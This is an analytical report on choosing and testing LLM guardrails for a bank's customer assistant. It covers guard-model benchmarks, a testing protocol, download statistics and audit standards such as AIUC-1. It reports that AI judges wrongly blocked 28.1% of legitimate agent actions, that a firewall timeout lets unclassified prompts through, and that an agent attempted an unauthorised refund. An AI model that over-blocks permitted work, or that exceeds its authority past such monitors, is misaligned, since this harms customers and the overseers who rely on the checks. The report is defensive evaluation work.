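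The models also did worse on subjects they were trained to catch. Meta reported an F1 of 94 for Llama Guard 3 on its own test data, but the model scored 34 in Bloomberg's category for violence, weapons, self-harm and similar subjects. Meta's and Bloomberg's definitions differ somewhat, but according to Gehrmann and colleagues that doesn't explain most of the drop.

Results can differ even between two finance tests. Llama Guard 3 caught 49% of the finance examples that Kang and colleagues used, more than twice its rate in Bloomberg's test. Their examples focus on fraud, insider trading and money laundering, which Meta's list covers as crimes. Bloomberg's list also includes investment tips, leaks of confidential business information and questions unrelated to finance. The bank's assistant will probably receive more requests like Bloomberg's examples than like Kang's.

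Training a guard model on the actual rules seems to work better than describing them in a prompt. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on material derived from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents. It scored an F1 of 90 on customers' questions and 85 on replies, compared with 79 and 64 for the best general-purpose model they tried. Most of the team work for Alibaba and were testing their own product, on questions produced by the same process as its training data, so another bank should expect lower scores. In 2.9% of the test pairs, a harmless question led to a reply that broke the rules, which a check on inputs alone could not catch.

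### Languages, long texts and actions

In the test by Wu and colleagues, 17 of 18 models scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones. The exception was Llama Guard 4, with an F1 of 69 in English and 57 in Chinese. The models may be better at Chinese, or the Chinese prompts may have been easier, since the team drew the two samples separately. The test covered only English and Chinese, so it doesn't provide the German figures that a bank in Frankfurt would want.

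Guardrails can do better when they see a whole conversation instead of a single request. Kang and colleagues left out the weakest guardrails and compared the other 14 on both. With conversations, 13 did better on cybersecurity examples and 12 on code generation, probably because a conversation gives more clues about what the user wants. Long texts can still be difficult. The models that Wu and colleagues tested had an average F1 of 76 on prompts, 71 on final replies and 66 on the reasoning before those replies. In the Alibaba test, where questions averaged 100 tokens and replies 1,723, the best general-purpose model scored 15 points lower on replies than on questions. Part of that gap arose because 73% of the questions broke the rules, compared with 31% of the replies.

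Guard models made for text do badly when the harm lies in an action. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model made for agents, compares models on three sets of recorded agent actions. Qwen3Guard averaged an F1 of 19 and Llama Guard 3 averaged 16, while the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 averaged 84. The makers of a rival product ran this test, but one would expect a large gap when a harmful tool call looks harmless as text.

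General-purpose models interpret actions better but can be too restrictive. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested 30 model set-ups on deciding whether an agent's action at work should go ahead. They stopped 28.1% of the actions that should have proceeded and allowed 1.0% of those they should have stopped. Blocking valid requests at a rate like 28.1% would be a serious problem for customers trying to freeze stolen cards.

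*OSGuard* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer. The best model it tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, judged 79.9% of actions correctly and made no mistakes on standard tasks. But no model averaged an F1 above 48 on cases where an added safety constraint made an otherwise normal action unsafe.

### Delay and cost

Bigger guard models cost more to run, but there is little evidence from tests that they perform better. Harsh and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.21) between model size and detection rate, which could easily be due to chance with 14 models. Wu and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an F1 of 85 on prompts, compared with 88 for a version 13 times its size. On reasoning, the scores were 72 and 76.

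Published delay figures are a poor guide to the delays a particular company will see. Artificial Analysis timed nearly all its models on B200-class chips, NVIDIA's high-end data-centre hardware, with one request at a time and no network in between. A bank that serves hundreds of customers at once on older chips would see longer delays. The Alan Turing Institute gives no measurements to support its range of 50 to 200 milliseconds. Delay also depends on whether the guardrail checks inputs or outputs. An input check can run while the main model starts work, but an output check may force the application to hold the reply until the check finishes.

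Guardrail vendors take part in much of the testing that covers cost. NVIDIA was a partner in the Artificial Analysis comparison, which included several NVIDIA models. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares the safety performance, cost and latency of Red Hat's own guardrails with those of Jev, one of a new class of fast, cheap classifiers. Such comparisons are most useful to a bank for their methods, which it can repeat on its own hardware.

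### The case for using them anyway

Even a mediocre guardrail can be worth having if it rarely flags harmless messages. In its default configuration, Llama Guard 3 caught more than a fifth of Bloomberg's problem messages and flagged one in 649 ordinary business questions, so a bank with no other check would benefit from using it.

Better guard models can remove most of the harmful output in a test. Of the replies that Wu and colleagues collected, 45% were unsafe, largely because safety training had been deliberately removed from two of the four language models. The best guard model for replies, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.6% of the unsafe ones. Blocking every reply it flagged would have cut the unsafe replies reaching users from 45% of all replies to about 5%, but would also have blocked 15% of the safe ones. That is far too many for a bank, which would need a higher threshold and have to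 accept a smaller reduction in unsafe replies.

Some evidence suggests that good results carry over to new data. Granite Guardian ranked first on GuardBench, an outside benchmark that combines 40 datasets. IBM hadn't previously tested the model on some of that data, according to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. IBM is reporting on its own model, though outsiders built the benchmark. Granite Guardian also did well in finance in the test by Kang and colleagues.

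A guardrail can help even when it fails to stop somebody the first time. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that a flag can lead to a review or an account suspension, so repeated attempts are risky for the person making them. Detection rates fall when people deliberately try to evade a guardrail, and the figures above don't measure how well it would detect those attempts.

### Why the scores don't transfer

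Suppose the bank picks Granite Guardian because it caught 86% of the finance examples. Language models wrote those examples to break particular rules, and those rule-breaking examples made up about half of the test set. The bank's real traffic contains typing errors, half-finished questions, several languages and almost no harmful requests. Precision falls when harm is rare, as the formula in the previous section shows. The detection and false-positive rates will also change because the messages are different.

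Harmless messages vary as much as harmful ones. All the safe prompts in the Domyn test come from a collection made for studying toxic language, and many are probably borderline. Bloomberg's business questions are clearly harmless. Messages from the bank's customers fall somewhere in between, since people who have just lost money to a scam use words like "fraud" and "stolen", and some swear.

*UniGuard* (2026) introduces a guard model but warns against treating good benchmark results as a guarantee of safety in real use. According to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can score well on compliance benchmarks and still break a particular institution's policies, and a high average can hide an unacceptable result on a critical task.

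### A minimal test for the bank

The bank can get usable figures from a fairly small test if it collects harmful and harmless items separately. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about three harmful ones, too few to measure a detection rate.

| Sample | Size | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 3,000 | Random draw from real traffic | False-positive rate of input checks |
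| Harmful messages | 300 | Past incidents, complaints, and examples from fraud and compliance staff | Detection rate of input checks |
| Draft replies | 300 good, 300 bad | The assistant's own output, with errors added where necessary | Both rates for output checks |
| Tool calls | 300 correct, 300 wrong | A test copy of the bank's systems | Wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed actions |

The sample sizes balance accuracy against labelling time. At half a minute each, the ordinary messages alone would take one person 25 hours to label. The bank should include every language its customers use and draw extra messages about fraud and lost cards, because false alarms do the most damage there. It should report the results for those extra messages separately so they don't distort the overall rate.

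Two people should label each item independently, using a written guide with examples from the bank's own policy, and a third should settle disagreements. The bank should also record how often the first two agree. In the Alibaba test, three financial experts initially agreed on 86.9% of labels, and the team discarded 30 of 1,050 items because the experts never agreed on them. If the bank's own staff can't agree on what counts as investment advice, it should fix the policy before attributing errors to the software.

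Next, the bank should set aside about a third of each sample for choosing thresholds and use the rest only for measurement, because testing a threshold on the messages used to choose it would make the result look better than it is. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, with Hamel Husain, 2026) reports that people often keep a default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. For teams that want ready-made software, Red Hat's *evaluating llm guardrail configs locally with evalhub* (2026) covers testing guardrail configurations on local machines.

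Every error rate needs a confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the test result. The Wilson interval works well for rates near 0 or 1. If p is the observed rate, n the number of items, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, then:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a check catches 240 of 300 harmful messages, its detection rate is 80%, with an interval from 75% to 84%. With 24 out of 30, the rate is still 80% but the interval runs from 63% to 90%, too wide to choose between most products. If a check flags 6 of 3,000 ordinary messages, its false-positive rate is 0.2% and the interval runs from 0.09% to 0.44%. On a million ordinary messages that means somewhere between 900 and 4,400 false alarms, so the bank should plan staffing for the higher number. (Using a third of the sample to choose thresholds makes these intervals wider, so a bank that needs this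 accuracy should label more.)

A result of zero errors needs a confidence interval too. With no errors in n items, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. ShieldGemma's default version raised no false alarms on Bloomberg's 649 business questions, so its true false-alarm rate could be almost 0.5%. If the bank's ownership check blocks all 300 calls for the wrong card, its true failure rate could be as high as 1%. For a check this important, the bank should also have engineers inspect the code.

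Before running the test, the bank should write down the results it will accept for each language and type of harm. Otherwise, good results on hate speech could hide the fact that the assistant gives tax advice in German.

The bank then has to repeat the test whenever it changes the main model, the guard model, a prompt or the software around them. A newer version can be worse in some categories. Between Llama Guard 3 and 4, the F1 for hate speech on one set of social media rules fell from 78 to 73, according to Kang and colleagues, even though the average across all categories had risen over the life of the series. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that the agent software around an unchanged language model also affects how well it complies with banking conduct rules, and that the effect differs between models. If the bank runs the old and new versions on the same items, staff only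 need to read the items on which the verdict changed.

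## How widely the libraries are used and how they spread

A bank could skip much of that testing if its auditors accepted a guardrail library on the grounds that most other companies rely on it. Download counts are the usual evidence for such a claim, and they are large. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails had 479,164 downloads in the 30 days to early December 2026 and 5.3 million in total, according to pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails*.

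### What the counts measure

Python programmers install these toolkits from PyPI, a public catalogue of free packages.

| Toolkit | Downloads in a month | Date of count | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | 479,164 | December 2026 | 7,200 |
| LLM Guard | 266,751 | Mid-2026 | 3,200 |
| Guardrails AI | Over 250,000 | September 2026 | 7,000 |
| pydantic-ai-shields | 246,634 | 2026 | – |
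| LlamaFirewall | 6,256 | May 2026 | – |

The count for LLM Guard comes from pepy.tech, and the count for LlamaFirewall, a Meta toolkit, comes from PyPI Stats' *llamafirewall*. The figure for Guardrails AI comes from Harvey (2026), which makes AI agents for lawyers and bought the start-up in September. The star counts come from beam's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails*, Cankurt, and Snyk's *guardrails-ai*.

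The fourth toolkit, *pydantic-ai-shields*, is a good reason to doubt that the download column measures influence. Its pepy.tech page describes an add-on for a single framework for building agents, but the add-on has about as many downloads as Guardrails AI, which Harvey credits with having "defined the abstractions the industry now builds on".

Many of the downloads probably come from automated builds. When a programmer changes an application, a build server often rebuilds it from scratch to test it, and may download every package again. pepy.tech's totals include these downloads. A bank team that triggers 20 builds a day for one assistant could generate 600 downloads a month, and about 800 such teams could account for all of NeMo's monthly downloads. The totals can also understate use, since another bank might download each version once, store it on an internal server and install it on a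 thousand machines.

The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls PyPI download counts "highly inaccurate." Local caches lower them, scripts can inflate them, and mirrors, which are copies of the catalogue, can push them either way. According to PyPI Stats, mirrors fetch each new release automatically, so frequent releases raise a toolkit's count. LLM Guard had no new release after May 2025, so it didn't get this boost after that. Cloudsmith's *llm-guard* lists nearly 60,000 weekly downloads of LLM Guard but only three other projects that depend on it. The second number suggests that few other developers were building on the toolkit, though it doesn't prove that nobody was using it, because it wouldn't include companies' private applications.

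Download counts for guard models are no better. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, counts every request for certain small files, usually a configuration file, as a download, according to its *Models Download Stats*. A server that only checks whether that file has changed can therefore add to the total without fetching the model. The site also doesn't remove repeat downloads by the same user, according to its *Publisher Analytics*, though publishers on its top plan can pay for more detailed logs. The smallest Qwen3Guard model had 3.1 million downloads and 73 likes, according to PromptLayer's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B*. Outsiders can't work out how many separate users that represents, though Alibaba may know.

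GitHub stars, which are bookmarks, give a different ranking from downloads. NeMo and Guardrails AI have almost the same number of stars. Forks, which are copies of the code that people make to change it, aren't much more informative. The Linux Foundation warns on its project-tracking site that fork counts can be artificially inflated.

NVIDIA may have the best data on usage. Its library sends an anonymous report when an application starts it, and further signals while it runs, unless the user opts out. The report lists how many rails the user has configured, which kinds are active and which built-in features are on. This comes close to showing whether companies run the relevant checks in live systems, which is what matters, and NVIDIA has promised to share adoption trends. But the identifier in each report is random and changes with every restart, so it is hard to count companies from the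 data. Many banks would presumably also block the reports.

NVIDIA also names some users: the telecoms software company Amdocs, the in-car assistant maker Cerence AI and the retailer Lowe's. These named users are better evidence of use than a million downloads, although NVIDIA chose them and none is a bank. NVIDIA's engineers were more cautious than its marketing. A mirrored copy of *NeMo Guardrails*, NVIDIA's 2025 introduction to version 0.17.0, calls the software a beta release and advises against using it in production. That warning was gone by spring 2026.

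An enterprise survey could in principle supply the missing figure for the share of companies that use these libraries. It would have to ask which product each company runs, in which live systems, and with which checks turned on, because a company with any kind of filter would answer yes to "Do you use AI guardrails?" Even a survey this detailed would miss tools that respondents don't know their company has.

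### Guardrails inside other products

Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic for other companies, sells a service called AI Gateway that passes requests between an application and its model supplier. Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes a setting that sends this traffic through Meta's Llama Guard 3. Customers choose whether to check prompts, replies or both, and whether to block, flag or ignore content in each hazard category. They don't have to install a guard model, so a security manager who turns this setting on might well name Cloudflare in a survey rather than Llama Guard.

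Cloudflare then put the same model into Firewall for AI, which sits in front of a company's application. Radwan and Deschamps explain in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* that it can block prompts without changing the application's code. At launch it covered Llama Guard's 13 default categories and checked only prompts. Several detectors run at the same time, with a two-second limit. If time runs out, the firewall uses whichever results have arrived, so a prompt can go through before Llama Guard has classified it. This is defensible for a shopping site, but a bank that knew about the limit might prefer to hold the message.

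So one decision at Cloudflare can bring Meta's training and MLCommons's hazard list to many companies at once. It also keeps an older model in use. Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* lists Llama Guard 3 at $0.484 per million input tokens, so a million checks of 500 tokens each cost about $242. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail also supports version 3 and, according to its page *Llama Guard*, deliberately leaves out version 4, partly because version 4 needs extra software to handle images. The older model also has a legal advantage for a bank in Frankfurt, because Meta's Llama 4 terms exclude EU companies and that exclusion doesn't cover Llama Guard 3. But Llama Guard 3 missed most of the problem messages in Bloomberg's finance test.

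A product can contain a guardrail that few customers turn on, so this kind of reach is easy to overstate. In November 2026 Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026) described the detection features of Cloudflare's firewall as a paid extra for enterprise customers. Cloudflare could also replace Llama Guard with another model, and its customers might not notice. Liao wrote that Llama Guard "currently" powers the gateway's checks and that Cloudflare planned to add other models.

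NeMo Guardrails spreads through suppliers in a similar way. Amdocs built it into a platform that it sells to telecoms companies, and Cerence AI passes it on to carmakers. NVIDIA also included it in a ready-made design for retail shopping assistants. The outsourcing and consulting companies TaskUs, Tech Mahindra and Wipro are integrating it into their services. If the bank hired Wipro to build its assistant, it could end up with NeMo Guardrails without comparing it with alternatives. If the consultants started from a configuration they had written for an earlier client, the bank would also inherit that client's thresholds.

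Ben, whose company sells a gateway, argues that checks should move out of libraries altogether. A library runs only where a programmer remembers to call it, and AI agents keep adding places where the call can be forgotten, whereas a gateway checks everything that passes through it. This is a fair point, but a gateway can lack the data it needs for a check. For example, it can inspect a model's request to freeze a card, but it can't determine whose card it is without access to the bank's records.

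### Why a product can become the norm

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David explained how a keyboard layout from the 1870s became almost impossible to replace. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David attributed this to three conditions: machines and typists' skills had to match, each new user made the layout cheaper for the next one, and retraining was expensive. Under those conditions, a small early lead can be enough to make a design the standard. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed the evidence that a better keyboard had lost, so the case supports the idea that defaults last more strongly than the idea that inferior designs win.

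Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro put the first part of this into a model in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). A buyer's net benefit from a product is:

net benefit = r + v(y) − p

Here r is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own, y is the number of users the buyer expects its network to have, v(y) is the extra value those users create, and p is the price. Incompatible products each have their own y. When two such products are free and equally good, the buyer should pick the one that seems likely to have more users. A product can therefore become widely used because buyers expect it to, which gives a vendor a good reason to announce that its product is already the standard.

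If the products are compatible, all their users count towards a single y. v(y) is then the same for both products, so buyers choose between them on quality and price. Katz and Shapiro found that companies with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility for this reason, while companies with small networks favour it.

Network effects between guardrail users are fairly weak, because one bank's output filter never has to communicate with another bank's. Users of a popular toolkit do benefit indirectly, from more tutorials, more add-ons and more job applicants who have used it. A widely used toolkit may also be easier to defend to an auditor, which would be another network effect.

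A free licence helps a library get into a company because a developer can try it without getting a purchase approved. Good documentation also makes a library easier to try. According to NVIDIA's instructions, adding NeMo to an existing application takes two steps, loading a configuration and sending requests through the library. But the main toolkits are all free and document their basic steps, so neither advantage explains why one would be used more than the others.

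The work needed to switch libraries varies a lot. Ben writes that most teams use only a few of LLM Guard's 35 scanners, typically the ones for personal data, leaked passwords and keys, prompt injection and sometimes toxicity. Replacing these is a modest project, though a team that used LLM Guard's vault to restore masked card numbers also has to replace that feature. A company that has scripted its conversations in Colang, NeMo's own language, has much more to rewrite.

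NVIDIA departs somewhat from what the model predicts for the company with the most downloads. It has built connections to competitors' detectors, so a developer can replace one detector with another while keeping NeMo. This compatibility doesn't extend to Colang, which Guardrails AI and LLM Guard don't use. NVIDIA therefore gives companies more freedom to choose their checks than to replace the software that coordinates them.

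Wrappers weaken even that hold. The any-guardrail library returns the same output fields for Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, so switching between them can take very little code. Their verdicts aren't equivalent, though. The wrapper returns no score for Llama Guard, while *Qwen3 Guard* describes scores of 0 for safe, 0.5 for controversial and 1 for unsafe, and a "strict" setting that determines whether controversial text passes. In the Domyn test, letting controversial text pass nearly halved Qwen3Guard's detection rate. A wrapper saves the bank some programming, but the bank still has to rerun its tests and get the new model approved, which probably takes more work than the programming. A labelled set of its own messages would do more than a wrapper to keep the bank free to switch.

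### A crowded market

In November 2026, Agent Security Index listed 17 tools for filtering the inputs and outputs of language models. Twelve were commercial products or cloud services, and five had an open-source edition. The list counts products rather than customers and leaves out guard models such as Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard, so the free share of the market could be larger than it appears. Artificial Analysis compared guard models from Meta, NVIDIA, Alibaba, IBM, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI.

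Banks probably default to the filter that comes with their cloud service. A bank that rents its model through Amazon, Microsoft or Google has already negotiated a contract with that company and reviewed its security, so adding the company's filter is much easier than getting new open-source software through the same process. Amazon's and Google's filters can also check traffic for models from other suppliers, so they don't tie the bank to one model. The claim that banks default to these filters is an inference from how large companies buy software, and usage figures from the three providers could overturn it. The cloud filters' advantage has little to do with quality, since Microsoft's caught almost none of the unsafe finance examples in the test by Kang and colleagues.

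The companies that sell banks their firewalls are selling guardrails too. F5, which sells network equipment and security, completed its purchase of CalypsoAI in September 2025. Check Point now sells Lakera Guard under its own name, and SentinelOne has built Prompt Security into its main platform. In October 2026, Fortinet announced a cloud version of its AI guardrails for existing firewall customers. A bank's security department may therefore add guardrails when it renews a contract, while the bank's developers are still comparing libraries.

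This evidence doesn't show that any of the free libraries is widely used. Among the toolkits, NeMo Guardrails comes closest, with the most downloads, active development and several suppliers that distribute it, but we don't know what share of companies run it in live systems, or how many of those have the right checks turned on. Llama Guard may reach more companies through Cloudflare than through any toolkit, and many of them wouldn't know they were using it. There is much stronger evidence that filtering itself is widely used. Artificial Analysis calls guard models "already an essential safety layer across AI deployments". NVIDIA was its partner in that work, but so many vendors would be unlikely to sell the same kind of product without demand for it.

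### Who looks after the free tools

Two of the five open-source entries in the index are inactive. Protect AI, now part of Palo Alto Networks, has archived LLM Guard, and Vigil, a small library for detecting prompt injection, has had no new code since January 2024. Harvey owns a third, Guardrails AI. The other two are NVIDIA's toolkit and Purple Llama, Meta's collection of safety tools, which includes Llama Guard and LlamaFirewall.

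Protect AI has stopped updating LLM Guard's code and, according to Cankurt, has also stopped maintaining the toolkit's models on Hugging Face, which several of the scanners depend on. Outsiders have tried to take over. The *llm guardrails maintained* project has fixed a known security flaw by updating a component, and the security company Akto has published its own copy of LLM Guard. DepScope, a package-tracking service, counted 125 weekly downloads of Akto's version. Download counts are a poor measure of use, but most of LLM Guard's users don't seem to have switched to that version.

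In October 2026 Cankurt recommended NeMo Guardrails or Guardrails AI as replacements for LLM Guard. A month earlier, Harvey had announced that Guardrails AI's founders and their team would join its product and engineering staff and immediately start work on Harvey's own AI projects. Harvey didn't commit in the announcement to keep developing the free toolkit. It might do so, since it plans to use the team's methods in its legal agents, but a bank that moved from LLM Guard to Guardrails AI could face the same problem twice. The bank wouldn't have learned of this risk from automated health ratings. In June 2026 Snyk, a software security company, rated the maintenance of Guardrails AI as "healthy" because the developers had published a release a week before and changed the code the previous day.

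NVIDIA has a commercial reason to keep developing the toolkit. It announced at launch that companies could get the toolkit as part of its paid enterprise software, according to *Right on Track*, and each guard model a customer runs adds work for the kind of chips NVIDIA sells. NVIDIA released version 0.25.0 on 19 November 2026, and the project lists 128 contributors.

Not everyone installs new releases promptly. In the three months to early December, 34% of NeMo's downloads were of version 0.24.1, but 16% were of version 0.21.0, which was current in the spring. Companies often stay on one version until they have tested a newer one, so that an untested update can't change what their guardrails block. This is sensible for a bank, but it means that two banks could both truthfully tell an auditor that they run NeMo Guardrails while using versions released months apart.

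## How checklists, certificates and buyers turn a tool into a requirement

Programmers choose which guardrail library to download, but auditors and buyers usually decide whether a company's safeguards are good enough. An auditor checks them against a list of controls, and a buyer may accept the resulting certificate without examining the safeguards. Either could therefore make a library compulsory in practice.

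### From a risk to an approval

Suppose the bank is also considering a ready-made assistant from an outside vendor, which has built its product with NeMo Guardrails. Five steps lead from a known danger to the bank's approval:

1. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, names prompt injection as a risk.
2. A standards writer turns the risk into a control, such as filtering messages before they reach the model.
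3. The vendor collects evidence, for example a screenshot of its filter's settings.
4. An auditor compares the evidence with the control and marks the control as met.
5. The bank's purchasing department sees the certificate and approves the vendor.

The purchasing department probably reads the certificate or a summary of the audit. If the vendor's filter catches only a quarter of problem messages, the department won't know unless the vendor measured this at step 3 and the auditor passed the figure on. The tool's name also tends to be left out, because OWASP and the standards writer describe a function. NeMo Guardrails may appear only in the screenshot.

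### What the lists ask for

Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. OWASP recommends seven measures against it, and a vendor that installed only a filter would be following one of them, "Implement input and output filtering". The others include giving the model as few privileges as possible, requiring human approval for high-risk actions and running simulated attacks. OWASP also warns that there may be no foolproof way to prevent prompt injection.

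OWASP published a separate list of risks for AI agents in December 2025. The first three are attacks that change an agent's goal, misuse of the agent's tools, and abuse of its identity and privileges. Text filters help mainly with the first. For the other two, the bank would do better to limit what the agent can do. *Input threats*, from OWASP's guide to AI security, recommends pairing detection with planned responses and logging which version of the model was in use.

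NIST, the US standards agency, recommends content filters in its 2024 Generative AI Profile, a voluntary guide with just over 200 suggested actions. The filters can be "rule-based or leverage additional machine learning models", which describes both Presidio and Llama Guard. NIST's general catalogue of security controls has a much broader requirement for output filtering. According to Open Security Architecture's *SI-15*, a company has to check that a program's output is "consistent with the expected content". The guidance uses SQL injection, an attack on databases, as an example. A vendor could offer its chatbot's output check as evidence for this control, although NIST had other kinds of software in mind.

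ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard under which IBM certified its Granite models, has no control specifically about filtering. Its annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as impact assessment, event logs and "AI system operation and monitoring". A company selects the controls that apply to it and must justify any it omits. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard covers a company's management system rather than the behaviour of its agents. A vendor could therefore be certified without running any guardrail if its own risk assessment supported that decision.

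The most detailed advice for banks comes from FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, whose members include large banks. FINOS's *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering* covers customers' messages, the model's replies, and internal documents that a bank sends to an outside service for indexing. These documents need filtering beforehand because indexing turns text into lists of numbers, which ordinary security tools can't inspect. FINOS considers fixed rules effective for email addresses but weak against subtle prompt injections, and suggests using a second model to judge those. For replies that would normally appear word by word, FINOS explains that the bank can either hold back the whole reply until the check finishes or show the text immediately and withdraw it if the check finds a problem, though the customer may already have read it.

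At the end of that entry, FINOS lists three tools as additional resources: LLM Guard, a prompt-injection detector called deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2, and ShieldLM, a safety detector for Chinese and English. The list is only a suggestion, but none of these documents gives banks more specific guidance on which guardrail to use. Protect AI made both LLM Guard and the prompt-injection detector, and has since archived LLM Guard. A bank that mistook the resource list for an approved list could install abandoned software.

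| Document | What it has on filtering | Does it name a free guardrail tool? |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's 2025 list for language models | One of seven measures against prompt injection | NeMo Guardrails, in the reading list for another risk |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | One of just over 200 suggested actions | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No specific control | No |
| FINOS's framework for banks | A full entry with technical advice | LLM Guard and two guard models, as resources |

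Free guardrail tools therefore only partly pass the checklist test, because the lists widely recommend filtering but don't require any particular product. FINOS's *Model Input Filtering and Sanitisation*, from a separate catalogue of controls for cloud services, likewise describes a function, which is to inspect input to "filter or sanitise adversarial queries". Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* similarly tells auditors to confirm that a company's controls include "input/output validation".

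Filtering could still become compulsory. FINOS compares AI filters with web application firewalls, which block attacks on websites. Tools of this kind are already compulsory for companies that handle payment cards under PCI DSS, a private standard that the card networks enforce through contracts. Version 3.2.1 let companies either review their public web applications for weaknesses or install a tool that blocks attacks. Under version 4, the tool has been mandatory since 31 March 2025. The standard gives web application firewalls as an example, but companies can choose whose firewall to buy. If guardrails follow the same path, the bank will have to run a filter, and NeMo Guardrails will be one of many that qualify.

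### Working through control B005

AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, gives auditors something more specific to check. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls, including B005: "Implement real-time input filtering using automated moderation tools."

AIUC reproduced the July 2026 version in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That version divides each control into things a company should do and things it may do. For B005, the company should filter inputs before they reach the model. AIUC's examples include writing custom rules, deciding whether to block or warn, and setting thresholds by the type and severity of the risk. The company may also explain its thresholds in writing, tell users when it blocks a message, and log flagged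 messages. Measuring how well the filter works, including how many harmful messages get past it, is also optional.

The evidence rules follow the same division. myctrl.tools' *Implement real-time input filtering*, a third-party copy from April 2026, lists the control, B005, as optional, with a review every 12 months. AIUC can change this between releases, so a vendor should check the current registry. The core evidence is the filter's configuration, typically a screenshot showing its rules, actions and thresholds. A report on false positives, missed messages and delay is only supplemental. The example tools are OpenAI's moderation service, Claude's content filtering, and products from VirtueAI, Hive and Spectrum Labs. None is a free toolkit, though a vendor using NeMo could presumably submit its NeMo configuration instead.

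A configuration screenshot shows an auditor which checks are on, but not what they catch. Changing one setting nearly halved Qwen3Guard's detection rate in the Domyn test, and a screenshot of either setting would presumably satisfy B005.

A screenshot also goes out of date. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns developers against treating guardrails as a "one-time configuration", because thresholds and lists of banned topics become less effective as attacks change. Another common mistake, according to AWS, is to check users' messages carefully but neglect tool outputs and retrieved documents. A vendor could make that mistake and still meet B005, which covers only inputs.

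### What the testing adds

AIUC-1 also includes tests of certified systems, so it would be unfair to judge the scheme by B005 alone. Requirement B001 calls for simulated attacks at least once a quarter, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and malicious tool calls. Five other requirements call for outside experts to test at least every three months for harmful outputs, replies outside the system's intended scope, risks specific to the customer, hallucinations and unsafe tool calls.

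These tests cover the whole system, so they can expose a weak filter that looked fine in a screenshot. They also provide a good reason to make B005 optional, since a scheme that tests results can let the vendor decide whether to use an input filter. An assistant that can read only the logged-in customer's data and cannot move money may be safer with no input filter than a more powerful assistant with a good one.

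How much the tests prove depends partly on how many attacks they include. If each attack independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, a test of 100 attacks has a 37% chance of finding no failures. Someone who makes 300 attempts against the finished product has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. The bank should therefore ask for the number of attacks as well as the result. For these tests, AIUC requires the vendor to document and fix problems, but it doesn't set a minimum detection rate.

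The tests also focus on mistakes in the assistant's answers and actions. If the vendor's filter blocks too many harmless messages, the system may do very well on tests for harmful outputs while customers with stolen cards can't get help. B005 addresses false positives only in the optional performance review. The bank would need to run its own sample of 3,000 ordinary messages through the filter to find this problem.

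For actions such as freezing a card, D003 matters more than B005. Under D003, a company should limit the agent to approved functions, check the details of each call, cap the number and value of transactions, and log what the agent does. AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The vendor shows the auditor its settings, limits and records of tool calls, and an independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. This evidence is much more convincing than a screenshot because the tester has tried to defeat the control.

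AIUC-1 also offers some protection against a developer quietly weakening a guardrail. Under requirement E004, a named person must approve certain changes, including adding or removing guardrails. Raising a threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 isn't listed, but the vendor could treat it as a material change. AIUC's example of a material change is a 10% shift in test performance. To know whether a new threshold caused such a shift, the vendor would have to measure the filter's performance, which B005 leaves optional.

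AIUC doesn't seem to regard input filtering as central for banks. When it matched its controls to the Financial Stability Board's 12 draft practices for financial institutions, it cited simulated attacks, access limits and tool controls, but not B005, its input-filtering control. The list was a selection, so the omission may not mean much.

### AIUC's several roles

Zeltser objects to how much of the process AIUC controls. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certification makes available. The vendor chooses an accredited auditor and, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", has considerable freedom to decide what the audit covers. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate the risky securities the banks had created, and many of the ratings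 were far too high.

AIUC also helps companies prepare for certification, which could make the conflict worse. Its team helps a company fix gaps in its policies and technology before AIUC tests the result, according to the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. This gives AIUC a reason to find that the fixes it helped design worked.

AIUC's founders reply that they have a strong reason to be strict, because AIUC loses money if a certified agent causes an insured loss. This is a real difference from rating agencies, which didn't have to cover investors' losses. American fire insurers set an encouraging precedent. They had to pay when faulty wiring burned a building down, so they supported Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s.

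The strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. If F is what AIUC earns from a client after paying any other insurers, p the chance of a claim, L the size of the claim and s the share that AIUC pays, then certifying and insuring the client loses money on average when:

s × p × L > F

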